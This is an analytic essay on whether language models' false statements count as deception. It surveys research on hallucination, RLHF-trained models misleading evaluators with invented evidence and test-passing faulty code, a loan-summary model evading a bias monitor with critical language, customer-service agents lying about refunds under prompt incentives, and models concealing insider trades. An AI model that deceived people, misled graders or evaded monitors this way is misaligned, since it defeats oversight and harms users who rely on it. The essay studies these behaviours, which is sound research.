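Language models make many false statements that no payoff can explain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers trace such answers to pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and to the tests developers later use to judge it.

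Their argument about pretraining uses the model as a classifier. Take a set of statements, half of them true and half random falsehoods, and count the model as accepting a statement if it gives that statement more than a certain probability. A model that hardly ever produces falsehoods must give them very little probability, so it will tend to sort the statements well. It follows that a model will produce falsehoods about any kind of fact that it cannot sort. Roughly,

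share of false statements produced ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly

if the possible falsehoods far outnumber the truths and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Birthdays follow no pattern, and there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if everything in the text is true. Being believed earns nothing in pretraining, so every account in this dispute should treat these dates as errors.

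### Guesses that earn points

Most later tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 points, while admitting ignorance earns 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined use this rule. The tenth grades answers from 1 to 10 but may still score an admission of ignorance below an answer with invented facts. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests may therefore be training them to guess.

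Whether a rewarded guess is deception depends on which guesses earned the reward. Over a thousand questions of this kind, a model that always guesses gets 300 right and 700 wrong, and all 300 of its points come from the right answers. A wrong answer earns 0, the same as "I don't know", so the model never gains from a false guess. But guessing earns more points overall than abstaining, so training that favors guessing produces false answers along with true ones. A benefit clause based only on the average score from guessing would therefore count the 700 false answers as deceptive.

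Selected function classifies these guesses better. The grader has the correct answers, so the guesses don't mislead it, and the function of the guessing habit is to get answers right. The false answers are by-products of that habit, like a nervous bird's false alarms. Birch's conditions also exclude the guesses, because a score of zero for a wrong answer does nothing to maintain the habit. A false answer produced by this habit is therefore an error, even if a user later believes it.

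The verdict can change if the grader makes mistakes. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff on written exams, and a bluff works only if the examiner falls for it. Four of the ten benchmarks use a language model as the grader, which may occasionally mark a wrong answer as correct. If it does this for one wrong answer in ten, the guess averages 0.37 points, including 0.07 from the grader's mistakes. Without those mistakes the guess would still average 0.3, so guessing would still earn points. But if wrong answers pass more often when they come with invented reasoning, training can favor the invented reasoning as well, and everything it adds to the score of a wrong answer comes from fooling the grader. Invented reasoning could therefore acquire the function of misleading even though the guess it supports doesn't have that function.

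Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in a test's instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 50% the penalty is one point, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, which is worse than admitting ignorance. In general, guessing is better than admitting ignorance only if the chance of being right exceeds *t*. This change would help to separate the two kinds of falsehood. A penalty discourages only errors that the grader notices, so any confident falsehoods that remained would be more likely to have succeeded by misleading the grader.

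### Training on human approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings, train a second model to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this makes a model more convincing when it is wrong. The paper used LLaMA-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B, which were small and are now old, so its figures are mainly of historical interest.

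In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it with two rewards, one from a model of people's judgments on the same kind of task and the other from a model of preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers. In the other task, the model wrote programs. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. This imitated the evaluators in a pilot study, who mostly ran two or three simple tests of their own.

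Afterward, 35 hired readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. The table compares their judgments of the models before and after RLHF.

| | Approval of all outputs | Evaluators' mistakes | Approval of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, reward from the same kind of task | up 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Answers, reward from Chatbot Arena | up 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
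| Programs | up 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The share of outputs that were actually correct barely rose. In the first row, evaluators made more mistakes than they would have by choosing between the two answers at random. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluators wrote.

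A critic could say that training made the model more persuasive in general, and that its success with wrong answers was a by-product. The figures allow a rough check. Evaluators who approve an output approve either a correct one or a wrong one, and those who make a mistake either approve a wrong output or reject a correct one. If the share of correct outputs stays the same, then

change in approved correct outputs = (change in approvals − change in mistakes) / 2

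where each change is in percentage points of all outputs. For programs this gives (14.3 − 14.4) / 2, or about zero, so practically all the additional approvals went to wrong programs. With the Chatbot Arena reward, approvals of correct answers rose by about 1 point and approvals of wrong answers by about 8. With the other reward, approvals of correct answers fell by about 5 points while approvals of wrong ones rose by about 11. General persuasiveness should have helped the correct outputs too.

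Wen and colleagues also ran a close version of the informed-receiver test, which checks whether a signal would still benefit the sender if the receiver knew the truth. They trained a version of the model on whether its outputs were correct, as if a rater always knew. That version gave more correct outputs, and when it was wrong it misled evaluators far less often. So the convincing falsehoods had spread because the reward failed to register errors. Under selected function, they count as deceptive if someone was misled when the reward was given.

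It is not obvious that anyone was misled during training, because a computer gave the reward. For the questions, the computer had learned from people's verdicts, including mistaken ones, so human errors help explain the model's answers. For the programs, the reward depended on two tests, and a test has no representation of the world that could be false. Artiga and Paternotte's later definition requires a false representation in the receiver, so it's doubtful that, on that definition, training gave the faulty programs the function of misleading anyone. Although the tests agreed with the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63), the evaluators who were misled by the programs had no part in producing them.

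### Habits and plans

Training can give a model's outputs the function of misleading even if the model doesn't plan to mislead anyone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarize loan applications. The reward favored applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitoring program penalized any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavored applicants in more critical language, which training selected because it kept the monitor from detecting the bias. This is a clear case of deception on the functional account, but Smith and colleagues can't tell whether the model plans to hide the bias or has merely acquired a reflex of criticizing some nationalities.

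Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception that Robert Mitchell developed for animals. A stick insect deceives passively, by its shape. An opossum that plays dead deceives by a conditioned response, and so may a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. A poker player who bluffs deceives tactically, by acting on a view of what the opponent will believe. Smith and colleagues want detectors for tactical deception because a system capable of it might evade ordinary safety tests. To distinguish a conditioned response from a tactic, they suggest changing what the receiver believes. If the dog keeps whining at a skeptical owner, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door.

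Wen and colleagues' results suggest that the distinction may matter inside a model too. They tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity and had caught nearly all the flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. On the RLHF model, it did little better than chance.

### Incentives in the prompt

A prompt can also make lying advantageous, whatever the model's training rewarded. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a preprint by researchers at the University of Notre Dame and three other universities, introduces KnownLieBench, a test of this. A model plays a customer-service agent handling refunds, insurance claims, debts and similar matters. In 64 of the 112 cases, a written rule entitles the customer to what they ask for. Before each conversation, the researchers ask the model a neutral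 question about what the customer is owed, and they score the model for lying only if it answers that question correctly.

In the main condition, the prompt gives the agent a private reason to refuse. In the refund case, it warns that paying a customer in cash will count against the agent's record and tells the agent to avoid this "by any means available to you in the conversation", without mentioning lying. Across 18 models, agents lied in about 24% to 25% of the scored conversations on average. When the prompt asked only for an accurate resolution, the rate was at most 2.1% in each of the 16 models for which the preprint gives it. When the prompt told the agent to lie, the average was about 69%. With the incentive alone, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied more than half the time.

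The models and cases were the same in each condition, so the incentive must have caused most of these lies. It is less certain that the agents knew they were lying. The neutral question doesn't cover an invented fee or deadline, and Smith and colleagues warn that a prompt can change what a model appears to believe, so its answer in one context is imperfect evidence of what it believes in another. In 15 models whose transcripts the researchers had kept, counting only conversations in which the agent never mentioned the remedy lowered the rate from 21.9% to 14.7%.

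The researchers also varied how far the customer, played by another language model, trusted the agent. This hardly affected how often agents lied, but among the 11 models that lied most, about 18% of lies succeeded with distrustful customers and 58% with trusting ones. By the test for the whining dog, the lying looks more like a habit that the incentive sets off than a judgment about what the customer will believe. But the evidence is weak, because the agent may often have lied before the customer's replies gave any sign of distrust.

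### Trying to train a model to lie

The same preprint includes a training experiment on one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Before the extra training, the model lied 51% of the time under the incentive, about twice the average for the 18 models. The researchers then tried to raise and lower this rate using two kinds of reward. One depended on whether the conversation ended as the company or as the customer would want. The other depended on whether GPT-5.1 judged that the agent had lied. The second reward had a separate baseline, in which the model lied 47% of the time. The table gives the change in the lying rate in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

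| Reward and training method | Reward favors the company | Reward favors the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome, training on the best conversations | +1 (−8 to +9) | −11 (−18 to −3) |
| Outcome, training on pairs of better and worse conversations | 0 (−8 to +8) | −5 (−14 to +2) |
| Outcome, reinforcement learning on new conversations | +2 (−6 to +10) | −2 (−10 to +6) |
| Judge's verdict, training on the best conversations | +5 (−4 to +13) | −2 (−11 to +6) |
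| Judge's verdict, training on pairs | +8 (−1 to +15) | −1 (−10 to +7) |

Neither reward clearly made the model lie more, and only one method clearly made it lie less. Reward might still teach a model to lie, since the training was brief and the intervals allow for increases of 8 to 15 points. The outcome reward may also have been a poor way to select lies. Only a tenth of the model's original conversations ended as the company wanted, and the customer caught about two thirds of its lies. An agent can also refuse a refund without lying, and an honest refusal earns the same reward.

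The 51% rate therefore can't be due to this training. Llama-3.1-8B already tended to lie when a prompt gave it a reason, and the experiment doesn't show where that tendency came from. Someone who takes the goal in the prompt as the benefit can already count the successful lies as deceptive. On the functional account, we can't decide whether they are deceptive without evidence about the model's earlier training or evidence that the model intends to mislead.

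### Games in which a false message might pay

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, varied the payoff of a false message more precisely. They had 18 models play simple games for points. The model chose option A or B and then wrote a message to the other player, who chose next. A message was a misreport if it named the option the model had not chosen. Under their definition, a misreport is deceptive only if it would help the model reach the goal in its prompt when a trusting reader acted on it. They do not claim that the models have intentions.

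In Matching Pennies, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a player can gain by sending a false message. Taylor and Bergen compared this game with one in which every payoff was zero, and 11 of the 18 models misreported significantly more often in Matching Pennies. In another comparison, 11 models misreported more when their message could affect the outcome than when the other player had already chosen. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the effect of the payoffs remained significant in only four models.

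The results were less clear for Stag Hunt, a game in which both players do best by cooperating. In the paper's results, four models misreported more in Matching Pennies than in Stag Hunt, but its discussion gives the number as one. Models that misreported in Stag Hunt mostly promised the cooperative option and then took the safe one (244 times, against 66 the other way around). Taylor and Bergen suggest that this may be self-protection, in which case misreporting could have benefited the models in that game too.

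The highest misreporting rates in Matching Pennies were about 50%. Taylor and Bergen point out that an ideally rational player facing another would also misreport half the time. At exactly that rate, a player's messages carry no information, so an opponent who has adapted to them isn't misled. A model whose messages had nothing to do with its choices would also misreport half the time, so the rate alone can't distinguish strategy from noise. Comparisons between conditions can, because a model that picked its messages at random would misreport just as often when the payoffs were zero.

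These results support the view that some models misreport partly because they would gain from it. The results come from older models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which stood to gain only points in a prompt. They also don't show whether the models learned to bluff through reward or from text about games. Adding "Remember that lying is morally wrong" made eight of the models misreport significantly less.

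### Two coins that deceive by chance

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, starts from a system that produces profitable lies although nothing in it aims at them. One coin flip determines whether the system trades on inside information, and another determines whether it says it did. In a quarter of its runs, it trades and doesn't admit it. A researcher who judged only the transcripts would call those runs deceitful. But the two flips are independent, so the system reports falsely half the time, whether or not lying would benefit it.

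The system gains when it trades and hides the trade, so it meets Skyrms's test just as an animal that makes a lucky mistake does. Past lies don't explain how the coins fall, so on the functional account the system doesn't deceive. Shkolnikov adds that weighting the coins to make the profitable combination more common wouldn't make the system intentionally deceitful, because the bias comes from outside. On the functional account, it matters why the coins are weighted. If the owner tries many pairs and keeps the one that makes the most money, and it does so because people believe its denials, then those denials have the function of misleading, even though the coins have no intentions.

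Shkolnikov uses the example to identify four mistaken inferences about deception in language models:

- *Deferred commitment*: a model's later report of a choice is taken as proof that it had already made that choice.
- *Selection misattribution*: a false answer is taken as proof that the model favored it, although models usually pick their words partly at random.
- *Utility misattribution*: a preference for a false answer is taken as proof that the model prefers it because misleading someone pays.
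- *Emergence misattribution*: deceptive behavior is taken as proof that the model came up with the deception itself, although the prompt or the training may have supplied it.

His paper is a single-author preprint by an independent researcher. He tested two models separately, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, whose open weights let him measure how probable each answer was before the model picked one. When he told a model to secretly choose one of ten numbers and later asked which it had chosen, its answers were spread across the ten. When the prompt had assigned it a number, it gave that number about 99.9% of the probability. In another experiment, the models answered yes-or-no questions about an equipment log. When they favored the true answer, the sampling settings usually made the false one impossible to select. In the minority of cases where it could still be selected, about one sampled answer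 in five was false.

### False denials and false admissions

Utility misattribution bears most directly on the requirement that the sender benefit, and Shkolnikov proposes a test for it. Suppose a model has traded on inside information and will lose its profit if it says so. Falsely denying the trade protects that profit, whereas a model that hasn't traded protects nothing by falsely admitting to a trade. A model that is simply inaccurate should make both errors about equally often. If a model makes false denials more often than false admissions, this is evidence that the advantage of misleading someone contributes to its false denials.

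A model that only imitated people could pass this test, because people deny wrongdoing far more often than they confess to things they haven't done. Shkolnikov also reports no result for this comparison. In his experiments, the model plays a trader who has received an inside tip and is asked whether it received such information. The true answer is always yes, so a false admission is impossible.

He varied the payoff instead, so that hiding the tip either kept the trader's gains or forfeited them. The models failed his checks on whether they had registered these rules, so he draws no conclusion about whether the payoff matters. In an exploratory analysis, telling the models that their objective was to maximize returns raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 percentage points when concealment kept the gains and by 3 when it forfeited them. The increases for Qwen were 9 and 4 points.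 This points away from a simple pursuit of profit, because the instruction should have made a model pursuing that objective conceal less when concealment forfeited the gains.

He found a clearer effect when he varied what the trader's manager knew. With the payoff held neutral, the preference for concealment when the manager had no other information about the trade was 33 points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen than when she already knew about the tip. The effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. It was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen for positively worded questions, but only 8 and 1 for negatively worded ones.

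This resembles the informed-receiver test, except that the prompt promised no gain for misleading the manager. If the models conceal more because she can be misled, they do so without any benefit specified in the prompt, and a clause that looks only for a benefit there would miss this concealment. A simpler explanation is that the sentence telling the model that the manager knows also reminds it of the true answer, by restating that the merger "was communicated to you before it was public". That reminder could make the true answer more likely regardless of how the model interprets the manager's knowledge. Shkolnikov's follow-up experiment therefore did not establish that the effect came from what the manager could be led to believe.

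His last experiment, which he did not preregister, concerns where a deceptive strategy comes from. Compared with giving the model only an objective and a reason to hide the tip, also telling it to pass the trade off as the result of public analysis raised its preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. He concludes that neither his experiments nor any others he knows of show that a deceptive objective belongs to the model itself, because the prompt or the training could have supplied it.

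That standard is reasonable for testing whether a model has goals of its own, as Shkolnikov wants to do. It would be too strict for deception, because a *Photuris* female's flash is deceptive even though she didn't invent it.
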